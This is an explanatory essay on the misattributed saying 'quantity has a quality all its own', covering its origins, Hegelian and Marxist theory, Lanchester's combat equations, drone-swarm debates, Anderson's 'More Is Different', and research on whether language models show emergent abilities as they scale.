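# "Quantity has a quality all its own": the saying, and the argument that scale brings new capabilities

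## What the saying means and where it came from

"Quantity has a quality all its own" is an English saying about the power of large numbers. People usually credit it to Joseph Stalin and sometimes to Lenin, though there is no good evidence that either said it. Military writers use it to argue that a big enough force of ordinary weapons can defeat a small force of excellent ones. Others use it for a stronger idea, that enough of something becomes a different sort of thing. The stronger idea matters in artificial intelligence, where developers have spent years building larger models and now also run many copies of one model at once.

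The sentence can express at least three claims:

- The outweighing claim: enough inferior units can beat a smaller number of better ones. Twenty people who have never picked apples will clear an orchard before one expert does. Nothing new in kind appears, since the expert could do the same work given more time.
- The threshold claim: past some amount, a system does something it could not do at all below that amount. A plank slightly too short for a stream is useless as a bridge, and a slightly longer one carries people across.
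- The interaction claim: many units that affect one another produce behaviour that no single unit shows. One car on an empty road cannot form a traffic jam. Many cars can, and the jam may creep backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Testing the outweighing claim requires finding how much quantity makes up for lower quality, such as how many novices equal one expert at a job, and whether that ratio holds as the numbers grow. It often doesn't. Workers such as pickers can get in each other's way, and some jobs can't be divided at all, which is why twenty weak chess players together don't play as well as a grandmaster. The threshold claim requires measurements at many amounts, close enough together to tell a sudden jump from a steep slope. The interaction claim requires comparing units that can affect one another with the same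 number of units kept apart. One case can satisfy two of the claims, as the traffic jam does if it forms only above a certain density of cars, but none of the three follows from another.

For AI, the difference between a larger model and more copies of a model matters in practice. Enlarging a model puts more into a single system and may change what that system can do, whereas a million copies of one model are a million workers with the same skills. If a larger model can do something that smaller ones could not, we still know little about what a million copies of a smaller model could do together. Likewise, the success of a large team of copies is weak evidence about what a larger model would learn.

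Some of the confusion comes from the word "quality", which can mean how good a thing is, as in an argument about tanks, or what kind of thing it is, as in the philosophy of Hegel and Marx. The first sense leads to the outweighing claim and the second to the other two. Both senses appear in the history of the saying.

### The search for a source

Wikiquote's volunteer editors list the saying as misattributed on their page *Joseph Stalin*. They report no evidence that the phrasing is Stalin's and say it does not appear in English translations of his philosophical works. Their earliest English example is from the US defence industry in 1979. They think the wording is modern and American, and "presumably" from the defence consultant Thomas A. Callaghan Jr.

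Bill Mullins (2021) later reported an older example in *quantity/quality*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. *Science* of 9 June 1978 (p. 1134) had quoted the line from Ruth Davis, then a senior research official at the US Department of Defense. Mullins gave the reference without the surrounding passage, so it is unclear from his message whether Davis offered the line as a new thought, as someone else's or as a commonplace.

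The saying may be older than the earliest example found. Searches turn up only the oldest printed use in the texts the searcher can reach, and an official who uses a neat phrase to a journalist may be repeating what colleagues have said for years. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Davis coined it. But the two early finds are about a year apart and both come from American defence circles, so the best guess is that the English wording took shape there.

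The saying spread rapidly from 1980, according to Mullins, and many early users credited Lenin, so Mullins asked the list whether a Russian version existed in Lenin's writings. Stephen Goranson (2021), in *quantity/quality*, replied the next day that this seemed unlikely, because so much of Lenin's work is available in English translation. Goranson also offered a loosely similar line from a 1912 edition of *Introduction to Metaphysics* by the French philosopher Henri Bergson, "quantity is quality in a nascent state", but there is no sign that anyone got the saying from Bergson.

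The argument from translation is a good reason to doubt that the saying was published, but a weaker reason to doubt that it was spoken. The difference matters more for Stalin than for Lenin, since some of Stalin's best-known remarks survive only because other people wrote them down. His question about how many divisions the Pope has, for instance, comes from Winston Churchill's history of the Second World War. But a remark preserved that way would appear in a memoir or a set of minutes, and neither Wikiquote's editors nor the two list members cite one.

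People also readily credit Stalin with hard-headed lines about numbers. Goranson suggested that the most famous of them, that one death is a tragedy and a million deaths a statistic, might have helped lead people to credit him with the quantity saying. Wikiquote's editors trace a version of the line about deaths to a French satirical newspaper of 1924, in which a diplomat makes the joke, and find the first attribution to Stalin in a *Washington Post* column of January 1947. Another supposed Stalin maxim, "no man, no problem", comes from a 1987 novel by Anatoly Rybakov, who later admitted having no source for it. Given this record, the number of people who credit Stalin with the quantity saying is very weak evidence that he said it.

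### What Stalin did publish

The saying resembles a principle in "Dialectical and Historical Materialism", a chapter of the Soviet Communist Party's official history, published in 1938. The chapter set out the party's philosophy under Stalin's name. Among its principles is the quantity-to-quality law, the Hegelian and Marxist thesis that gradual change in amount leads, at certain points, to a change of kind. Stalin restated this law but did not invent it, and the chapter omits another of the traditional laws of dialectics. Some Soviet and East European Marxists believed that the philosopher Mark Mitin wrote the chapter, while others think that Stalin would never have trusted a subordinate with it.

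The chapter may well explain the attribution. It was a central text of Soviet doctrine, and a Western reader who dimly remembered that Stalin had written something about quantity and quality could easily have supplied the rest, though this is only a reasonable guess. In any case, the law is not the same as the saying. The law describes a process with a turning point, and the chapter uses it to argue that capitalism gives way to socialism through revolution rather than slow reform. It does not follow that a general should prefer many cheap tanks to a few good ones. The socialist column *Cooking the Books* also separates the law from the saying when discussing Lenin, who had read Hegel and did write about quantity and quality together. On the column's reading, the saying most plausibly means just that numbers make a difference, which is trite and has nothing to do with the law. The column is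 right about the military use but goes slightly too far, because someone who uses the saying for the threshold claim is asserting something very close to the law.

In a note below their verdict, Wikiquote's editors say that Stalin may have used the wording before the Second World War, and that his Russian-language books contain evidence of it. They link to an example but don't quote the Russian or name a book. A reader could easily mistake a Russian statement of the law for the saying, so the note is weak evidence without the sentence itself. Still, it is a reason to call the attribution unsupported rather than disproved.

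Stalin's documented statements about numbers only partly fit the saying. In the autumn of 1941 he sent factory managers a furious telegram demanding more Il-2 attack aircraft, because one of them was producing only one a day. But in *Anarchism or Socialism*, from 1906, he scolded comrades who thought the anarchists harmless because they had no masses behind them. He wrote that a doctrine's truth mattered, not the size of its following at the time.

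### Soviet numbers and Western quality

The saying caught on while American planners were worrying about this trade. On 20 March 1978, less than three months before the issue of *Science* that Mullins found, Ruth Davis (1978), in *Statement on the Science and Technology Program*, asked a committee of the US House of Representatives for $2.6 billion for military research aimed at "technological superiority". Davis listed four measures of one side's advantage over another: the quantity of its assets, their quality, when they become available and where they are. Davis clearly used "quality" to mean how good a weapon is.

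Davis then described the battle the planners had in mind, in which two Soviet armoured divisions attack in Europe while a third waits behind them, ready to advance through any gap. Guided anti-tank weapons such as the TOW missile, along with unguided guns and rockets, were expected to "blunt a numerically superior force" at the front. The reserve division was the harder problem because American forces had only a limited ability to hit targets that far back. Davis wanted munitions that could find a tank by themselves at night and eventually through smoke and bad weather. Davis told the committee that the forces could not be expected to stabilise the battlefield without significant advances of this sort.

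The testimony is therefore a request for money to counter the danger that the outweighing claim describes. In this argument, enough Soviet tanks would win unless each American weapon became good enough to make up for the difference in numbers. The argument does not assume that adding more tanks brings new capabilities.

By 1980 the Soviet Union had some 50,000 tanks, five times the American total, according to Sandboxx's *In 1980 the US Army feared Russian tanks were invincible*, an article about a US Army study from that year which stayed secret until 2014. American leaders had long reassured themselves that better technology, training and tactics would make up for the smaller numbers. The fear at the end of the 1970s was that this was no longer true, because the new Soviet T-72 seemed to outclass the American M60 tanks as well as outnumber them. A saying that gives numbers a merit of their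 own would have suited that mood. It did spread rapidly from 1980, but the matching dates only suggest a connection.

### Lenin at the Security Council

The saying was still being credited to Lenin forty years later, at the United Nations. On 10 April 2018, three days after a reported chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution in the Security Council that would have set up an investigation. Before the vote, the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, had predicted that the American ambassador would "painstakingly enumerate" Russia's vetoes on Syria. After the vote, the British ambassador, Karen Pierce, took this to mean that the number of vetoes didn't matter, and disagreed: "To quote Lenin, quantity has a quality all of its own." The exchange is in the Security Council's verbatim record, *The situation in the Middle East* (2018). The British government's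 text of Pierce's speech, *Explanation of vote in UNSCR to establish investigation in Syria*, also includes the line and the credit to Lenin.

Nebenzia did not challenge the attribution. He said he was very happy that a British colleague knew the classics of Marxism-Leninism, added that this was not surprising since Marx is buried in London, and offered "another quotation from Lenin", the title of the article "Better Fewer, but Better". Lenin did write that article, one of his last, in 1923, about reforming the Soviet state apparatus. Pierce replied later in the meeting that Marx must be turning in his grave. The exchange is poor evidence about what Lenin said, since a diplomat scoring a point has no reason to check a source, but it shows that the false attribution can go unchallenged even in front of a Russian ambassador.

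The two ambassadors were also arguing about different claims. By the Dutch ambassador's count, this was Russia's twelfth veto on Syria and its sixth on chemical weapons. Pierce argued that so many vetoes had called Russia's credibility as a Council member into question. This is closest to the threshold claim, that the same act becomes something else if repeated often enough, though Pierce did not say at which veto that happened. Lenin's title, which means that a few good things are worth more than many poor ones, is a reply to the outweighing claim, so it does not rebut Pierce's point.

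### The wording in writing about AI

Writers on military robots have used the saying directly. The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018), a blog post from an American organisation that studies the history of combat, uses it as the headline for a discussion of robot swarms. The post also gives a variant, "mass has a quality all of its own", and notes that people usually credit it to Stalin. Its argument comes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who had written the day before that robots can be cheap and expendable and can therefore overwhelm an enemy by mass. Scharre does not use the saying in the messages the post quotes; the Institute added it.

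This is the Cold War meaning applied to new machines, and the objection to it is also old. A reader commented under the post that they had started to detest the line. They argued that any fight depends on the numbers and quality of both sides, and that Soviet forces in the Second World War were a good deal more efficient than their reputation for winning by numbers suggests. The comment gives no figures, but its main point is sound. The claim that quantity outweighs quality means little until someone states how much worse the cheap units are and how many of them there will be.

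The argument also appears in research on language models, without the saying. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues published the main paper on emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For the idea that a change in amount can bring a change in kind, they cite the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" rather than Stalin or Lenin.

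## Theories of how more could become different

Anderson's essay is one of several attempts to explain how a change in amount could bring a change in kind, and these theories support different claims. The oldest is the quantity-to-quality law, which Marx and Engels took from Hegel. Another, from military analysts, is a pair of equations for calculating how many poor units equal a good one.

### The quantity-to-quality law

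Hegel's version is part of his account of "measure", his name for a quality that depends on an amount. In *Science of Logic*, he describes a thing as having a range within which its amount can vary without altering what it is. Past a certain point, a further change in amount gives it a new quality with its own range, and this repeats along what he calls a "nodal line". He insists that each transition is a "leap". The amounts before and after it can be as close as one likes, but in his view only the amount changes gradually, so the gradualness can't explain the new quality. *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (Burbidge, 1997) quotes Hegel's example of water, which does not harden little by little as it cools. The British philosopher McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, thought Hegel's whole treatment of measure invalid.

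Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, relied on examples instead. In *Anti-Dühring*, his 1877 attack on the German philosopher Eugen Dühring, he too starts with water, which at normal pressure freezes at 0°C and boils at 100°C. These thresholds are real, but the quantity that changes is temperature. Twice as much water still boils at 100°C, so the example has little to do with having more of something, which is what the saying is about.

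Engels's chemical examples come closer. Each fatty acid in a series has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last. By his figures, the first five boil at 100, 118, 140, 162 and 175°C. Each is a different substance, but the boiling point rises in modest steps, with no apparent leap. In another series, the paraffins, the smallest member is a gas and the largest that Engels knew of is a solid that melts at 21°C. The state changes along the series, but this happens because the boiling and melting points rise past room temperature.

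Marx's example of money turning into capital works in much the same way. Suppose a labourer works twelve hours a day, eight to cover his wages and four as surplus for his employer. An employer with two labourers gets eight hours of surplus, just enough to live as well as one of them. To live twice as well and put half of the surplus back into the business, he needs eight labourers and four times as much money. Marx counts him as a capitalist only at that point. Each labourer, including the eighth, adds the same four hours of surplus, but with the eighth the total is enough to meet a fixed requirement, just as a plank can be long enough to reach across the stream. The example supports the threshold claim without any leap in the underlying process.

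Dühring thought the argument comical. He read Marx as reasoning that because quantity turns into quality, a sum of money becomes capital once it is big enough. Engels replied that Dühring had it backwards, because Marx first worked out the minimum sum from wages and hours and only then remarked that the result bears out Hegel's law. The reply is fair to the passage Engels quotes, but if the economics establishes the minimum without the law, then the law hasn't explained anything.

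Andy Blunden, who writes on Hegel, made that complaint more generally in *Re: Neoformation and developmental change* (2017), a message to an academic mailing list. He wrote that the law "tells us absolutely nothing about any actual process of development". Describing melting ice in these terms doesn't explain how ice melts, or at what temperature and pressure. If the law is only meant to direct attention to turning points, as a defender could answer, then it can't serve as evidence that a particular system has one, and anyone who cites it about a larger AI model still has to measure the model. Even within the socialist tradition, *Complicating the Quantity-Quality Transition* (2021) describes almost no theoretical progress since the late nineteenth century and treats the transition as an "umbrella" notion covering many different processes.

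Engels's last example is the most useful one for the saying, because it is about numbers of fighters. Napoleon had compared his French cavalry, who rode badly but had discipline, with the Mamelukes he fought in Egypt, who were the finest horsemen of their time in single combat but had none. By his reckoning:

- When 2 Mamelukes met 3 Frenchmen, the Mamelukes had the advantage.
- With 100 riders on each side, the fight was even.
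- With 300 on each side, the French usually won.
- 1,000 Frenchmen always beat 1,500 Mamelukes.

Numbers alone can't explain the French advantage, because the Mamelukes had the larger force in the largest fight and lost. Engels credits discipline, meaning closed order and planned use of the troops, and adds that a detachment needs a certain minimum size before discipline can have its effect. This is mainly a case of the interaction claim, though it also involves a threshold. The French gained from numbers because of what the riders did for one another, while a larger Mameluke force only had more excellent individuals. Engels also borrows Marx's phrase "new power" for what people create by working together, which differs from the sum of their separate forces. The figures are a general's impressions and suspiciously round, so they illustrate the claim but are weak evidence for it.

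### Lanchester's equations

Napoleon's figures imply that a French rider's worth depended on the size of the fight. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester, writing during the First World War, proposed a simpler model in which each unit's worth stays fixed. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. If everyone can see and aim at the enemy, then

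dA/dt = −bB
dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, so dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA. The sign of aA² − bB² determines the winner. The rate of change of this quantity is 2aA(dA/dt) − 2bB(dB/dt) = −2abAB + 2abAB = 0, so it keeps its starting value for the whole battle. If that value is positive, side A can't run out of units first, because aA² − bB² would then be negative.

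MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls aA² and bB² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit (a or b) and to the square of the number of units (A or B), hence the name "square law". The number is squared because a larger side both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through.

Suppose 100 units face 200. They draw if a × 100² = b × 200², so each unit on the smaller side has to be four times as effective as each unit on the larger. If all the units are equally good, the larger side destroys all 100 of its opponents and loses about 27 units, leaving √(200² − 100²), or about 173.

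This is the outweighing claim in exact form. No unit does anything at the end that it couldn't do at the start, and a larger army is just a stronger one. The winner changes when the smaller side's advantage passes four to one, but nothing else changes abruptly at that point. At 3.9 to one the 200 win with about 32 units left, and at 4.1 to one the 100 win with about 16.

The extra advantage from numbers also depends on all the units fighting at once. MacKay works through a case in which one side has half as many units as the enemy, each three times as effective. That side loses, because its units would have to be four times as effective to make up for their smaller number. But if it can split the enemy into two equal halves and fight them one after the other, it wins with nearly 60 per cent of its units left.

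Lanchester's other law, the linear law, gives larger forces less of an advantage. Artillery firing blindly into an area hits more targets when the area contains more of them. Each side's losses are then proportional to A multiplied by B, and aA − bB stays constant. Under this law, the 100 units need to be only twice as effective as the 200 to draw. If all the units are equally effective, the 200 still win, but with 100 left instead of 173. Lanchester thought that strength was also proportional to numbers in ancient hand-to-hand fighting.

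Neither law can reproduce the Mameluke figures. Under the square law, two Mamelukes can beat three Frenchmen only if each Mameluke is worth more than 2.25 Frenchmen, but 1,000 Frenchmen can beat 1,500 Mamelukes only if each Frenchman is worth more than 2.25 Mamelukes. The relative worth of one rider would have to change at least fivefold between the skirmish and the battle. The equations treat that worth as a fixed input, so they can't account for what a formation adds.

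### Tests against real battles

The square law's best result comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1945. J. H. Engel reported a good fit in 1954, and Stymfal repeated the work with modern computing in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (2022). Over the 36 days of the battle, the square law matched American troop strength with an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.903 for the linear law. In the best square-law fit, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American, which must partly reflect the benefit of fighting from prepared positions. The defenders still lost, because 21,500 of them faced 54,000 Americans at the start and 19,000 more within a week.

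That looks like numbers outweighing quality, much as Lanchester described. But Stymfal also tried a large range of other exponents, and many gave an R² above 0.99, so Iwo Jima is consistent with the square law but also with other exponents. A smoothly changing troop count is easy to fit, and the Japanese side of the daily curve came from the model rather than from records.

Lanchester's equations fit larger samples of battles much less well. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, used sixty engagements from the Italian campaigns of 1943 and 1944, most of them two or three days long, to estimate an exponent that should be 0 under the square law, 1 under the linear law and somewhere in between for a mixture. The estimate was −0.594, which, taken literally, would mean that troops become deadlier as they lose men. An earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905 had produced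 similar values, and the ratio of forces was not a good predictor of who won in either set.

Fain then replaced the headcounts with scores that allowed for terrain, weather and defensive posture, and for morale and leadership where the records were good enough. The exponent moved to 0.466, inside the expected range. The correlation was still weak, though, and Fain admitted that the change distorted Lanchester's idea. The result hints that the headcounts left out something important about how the troops fought. Fain still thought that casualties depend on the sizes of the forces, but not in a simple way.

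Daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, two big battles of the Second World War, don't support the square law either. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted well and that, with the right coefficients, all gave about the same result. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land combat since 1975, including Fain's, and reports that none established the square law. Seven of the nine reuse Kursk or the Ardennes, so the list is somewhat weaker evidence against the law than it seems. MacKay attributes the poor fits to the fact that good records tend to come from strings of small, separate engagements, whereas the model assumes one continuous mêlée.

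Some evidence supports a weaker law. Hartley and Kruse (1989), in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, analyzed two sets of land battles, one of 92 and one of 83, and air fighting from the Battle of Britain. Their results pointed to a law under which strength grows more slowly than numbers. MacKay reports exponents from a related analysis by Hartley, under which strength grows roughly as the number of units to the power 0.7. In that case, 100 units facing 200 need to be only about 1.6 times as effective to draw, compared with four times under the square law. The claim that numbers outweigh quality in real forces therefore depends on an exchange rate that nobody has established.

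### Cheap robots against cheap shells

Paul Scharre's case for military robots is partly a modern version of the outweighing claim. In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, Scharre (2015) starts with the Second World War. By 1944 the Allies were building over 51,000 tanks a year to Germany's 17,800, although many of the German tanks were better. Since then, American weapons have become so expensive that the United States can afford fewer and fewer of them. Scharre argues that robots could reverse this because a vehicle with nobody inside doesn't need to survive. The army could convert old vehicles too thinly armoured for human crews into robots for tens of thousands of dollars each.

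Part of the argument is about saturation, which is a threshold. Most defences can deal with only so many attackers at once. If a battery can stop twenty missiles, an attack with twenty achieves nothing, but an attack with thirty gets ten through. Scharre also wants the swarm as a whole to have superior quality, even if each robot is worse than its opponent. Low cost and large numbers might be enough for that. An earlier report, *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre, 2014), adds coordination between the robots. This brings in the interaction claim, which needs its own evidence because drones can be numerous without interacting.

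The Israeli military analyst Shmuel Shmuel argued in *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival* (2018) that defenders would have the advantage against large drone swarms. Shmuel reasoned that no drone can be cheap, fast, agile and long-ranged all at once, so a very large swarm has to consist of slow, fragile drones, which are good targets for guns. A 105 mm shell cost about $3,000, while military drones started at about $28,000, and the computing that lets drones fly together also lets gunners track and hit them. Shmuel assumed that one shell would destroy any drone within 50 metres of the burst, so a single shot might bring down several.

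This reply is stronger than a comparison of prices because it changes which of Lanchester's laws applies. A bursting shell kills more drones when they are closer together, as in the linear law, so the attackers lose the extra advantage that the square law gives to a larger force. They could spread the drones out, but that would make it harder for the drones to arrive together and saturate the defence.

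The prices are less certain. Shmuel wrote that drones would have to become cheaper by orders of magnitude to match the cost of one shell, but by the article's own figures the gap is about nine to one at the bottom of the range. At the $200 per drone that the article takes from the swarm's supporters, one shell costs as much as fifteen drones. The 50-metre radius is also an assumption, based on what shells do to people on the ground. In the messages that the Dupuy Institute quoted, Scharre conceded that guns can shoot drones down but still defended the case for cheap mass. So the dispute depends on the costs of building a drone and shooting one down, both of which can change. Combat had done little to settle it by the autumn of 2025, when Bolen (2025) wrote in *Achtung—Swarm!* that armies had so far used drones singly or in small groups.

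### "More Is Different"

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is partly a solid-state physicist's complaint about colleagues who thought that only particle physics was fundamental. Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denies that someone who knew those laws could work out the rest of the world from them. He argues that at each level, from particles to chemistry to living cells to societies, scientists need new concepts and laws, and that finding them is research as fundamental as any other.

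His main evidence is symmetry breaking. A symmetrical law treats certain alternatives, such as left and right, alike, but many large objects governed by such a law still end up with only one of them.

Anderson begins with a small molecule, ammonia, in which one nitrogen atom sits at the tip of a pyramid above three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen could equally sit below them, and quantum mechanics lets it pass from one side to the other about 30 billion times a second. The only unchanging state is an equal mixture of both pyramids, which favours neither side, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its left-handed or right-handed form. The largest examples are crystals in which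 the electric charge is lopsided in the same direction throughout. The opposite direction would have exactly the same energy, but the crystal won't switch to it within the age of the universe.

The series is less purely about number than the essay's title suggests. The first three molecules have four atoms each, and the heavier atoms slow the flipping. The change is also gradual, with flips becoming rarer until, in practice, they stop. Anderson explains that perfectly sharp transitions exist only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles. Everyday objects come so close to this limit that the difference doesn't show. Engels's water freezes sharply at 0°C because even a drop contains a vast number of molecules, whereas a cluster of ten has no exact freezing point.

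How particles interact matters as much as how many there are. In Anderson's example of sugar, living things make molecules of only one handedness, but a chemist who makes sugar under ordinary conditions gets, on average, equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules. Making a million times as many does not change that if the molecules do not interact. The atoms in a crystal, however, hold one another in fixed positions, so a push on one side moves the whole block, which gives the crystal a rigidity that no single atom has.

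The essay therefore supports the interaction claim well, but it supports the threshold claim only where the interactions produce something like a phase transition. Anderson did not argue that any increase brings novelty. Later work also distinguishes the two ideas. In the long review *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its individual parts lack, and finds that nobody has established whether a sudden jump is necessary or sufficient for such a property.

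The essay also doesn't offer a way to predict what will appear. Physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance, for 30 years before anyone explained it. Anderson warned that there may be no useful parallel between the simple cases in physics and the complicated ones in biology and culture, even though he closed by quoting Marx on quantity and quality. Two decades later, in *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) was still uneasy about grand theories that force such ideas from one subject onto another, and preferred specific, testable mechanisms.

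Researchers who cite Anderson for emergent abilities are drawing an analogy between language models and very different systems, such as crystals. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, since the parts of a network act on one another and a large network may well need concepts that a small one does not. But nobody can use it to predict which abilities will appear, at what size, or whether they will appear suddenly. The analogy is more discouraging for parallel copies of a model, because copies that never exchange anything are like the sugar molecules in the chemist's flask.

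## Measurements of AI models as they grow

Researchers can test the threshold claim on single AI models by training the same kind of model at many sizes, giving each model the same test, and looking for a jump in the results. The most consistent finding so far is a smooth curve.

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average over a large body of text measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. In 2020 researchers at the AI company OpenAI found that this average falls as a power of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

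L = k × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Similar laws relate loss to the amount of training text and to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

With an exponent that small, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". He measures quality as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of quality, and computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. Other measures of quality are possible, and Ord grants that AI's effects in the world may scale much better than the loss does. Each of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and Ord agrees that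 each was perceptibly better.

Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had already pointed to this mismatch in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Its loss matched the scaling law's prediction. But GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which Branwen considered different in kind from what GPT-2 did. Branwen knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that this ability would appear at that size, or who could say what a larger model would learn.

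Branwen also suggested how such a change might happen. A small network can memorise thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. As the training text includes more sums, memorising them takes more space, until the general method can predict the text using less. This is a plausible way for a threshold to arise, though the essay doesn't measure it.

In the essay, Branwen concludes that the loss halved from 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3, but the first figure uses logarithms to base 2 and the second uses natural logarithms. Measured in the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. This makes the puzzle harder, because a modest improvement in prediction came with a large change in what the model could do.

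### Jumps in test scores

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They argued that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models, which lack it. They plotted published test scores for several families of models against training compute, rather than training new models, and looked for scores that stay near chance and then rise well above it.

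On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

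Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, support the threshold claim especially well. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later scored clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters, though not at 62 billion. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence that a larger model of the same design would never succeed.

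Scale alone doesn't determine when a model gains an ability. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to do arithmetic at different sizes, and Wei and colleagues expect better training data to let smaller models gain the same abilities. Much smaller models trained later on better-chosen text easily outperform GPT-3.

The models with published scores are also too far apart in size to show where a jump occurs. For three-digit addition, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Nearly all of the rise comes between the last two sizes, a thirteenfold gap with no measurements. The shape of the curve also depends on the axis. Wei and colleagues plotted scale logarithmically, giving each tenfold increase the same width. On an ordinary axis, the score rises by one percentage point per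 billion parameters between 6 billion and 13 billion, and by less than half a point per billion after that. A logarithmic axis is sensible when loss follows a power law, but three points on it are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

### Does the marking make the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

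| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model whose probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has improved a great deal, but its score barely changes. The much smaller step from 0.8 to 0.95 then looks like a breakthrough. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 100 tokens, an increase from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the success rate from 0.6% to 37%. The formula assumes that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but found that the formula still reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

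They then tested the idea by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers seemed to jump with model size when only exact answers counted. But the same outputs improved steadily with size when the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer.

They also gave the models more problems. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred sums, so it will look as if it can't add. With enough sums, even the smallest models did better than chance at getting the exact answer. The smaller models therefore had some ability on these tasks, though they rarely succeeded. The smooth curves are based on four models, so they share the jumps' weakness of wide gaps between model sizes.

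For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two marking methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving a point only if the model rated the correct option most likely. Both methods are common, so the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use them. Re-marking the same tasks was a better test. LaMDA's jumps in score on multiple-choice questions disappeared when the score reflected how much probability the model gave the correct option.

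The researchers also created apparent jumps in ability by changing the measurement. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

But all-or-nothing marking is sometimes the right choice, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a user who needs exact sums gets little from a model that is usually one digit out. A model that improves smoothly can therefore still cross a real threshold in usefulness, as when steady growth meets a fixed requirement in Marx's example of the eighth labourer. Such a threshold doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model, though Schaeffer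 and colleagues don't claim that real emergent abilities are impossible.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the marking explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw loss improve among small models whose scores stayed near chance, as the explanation predicts. But scores also jump on classification tasks, where the model picks one option from a list, so errors can't accumulate over a long answer.

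Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too, because a tiny rise in the right option's probability can put it ahead of the others. This explains a sudden change on a single question. But a large test has thousands of questions, and if models started getting different questions right at different sizes, the average score would climb gradually. The average jumps only if models start getting many questions right at about the same size, and the marking rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

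### Two ways to get a plateau or a smooth curve

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 language models using a continuous score based on the probability each model assigned to the right option. On questions in Persian, the jump in performance disappeared, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. On MMLU and arithmetic, the score still rose sharply past a threshold. The scoring method therefore explains some of the jumps but not all.

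Wu and Lo then sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how badly the models below the threshold had done on them. On the hardest questions, performance first got worse with scale and later improved. On the easiest, it improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly changed. The score began to rise sharply at about the model size where performance on the easiest questions started improving again.

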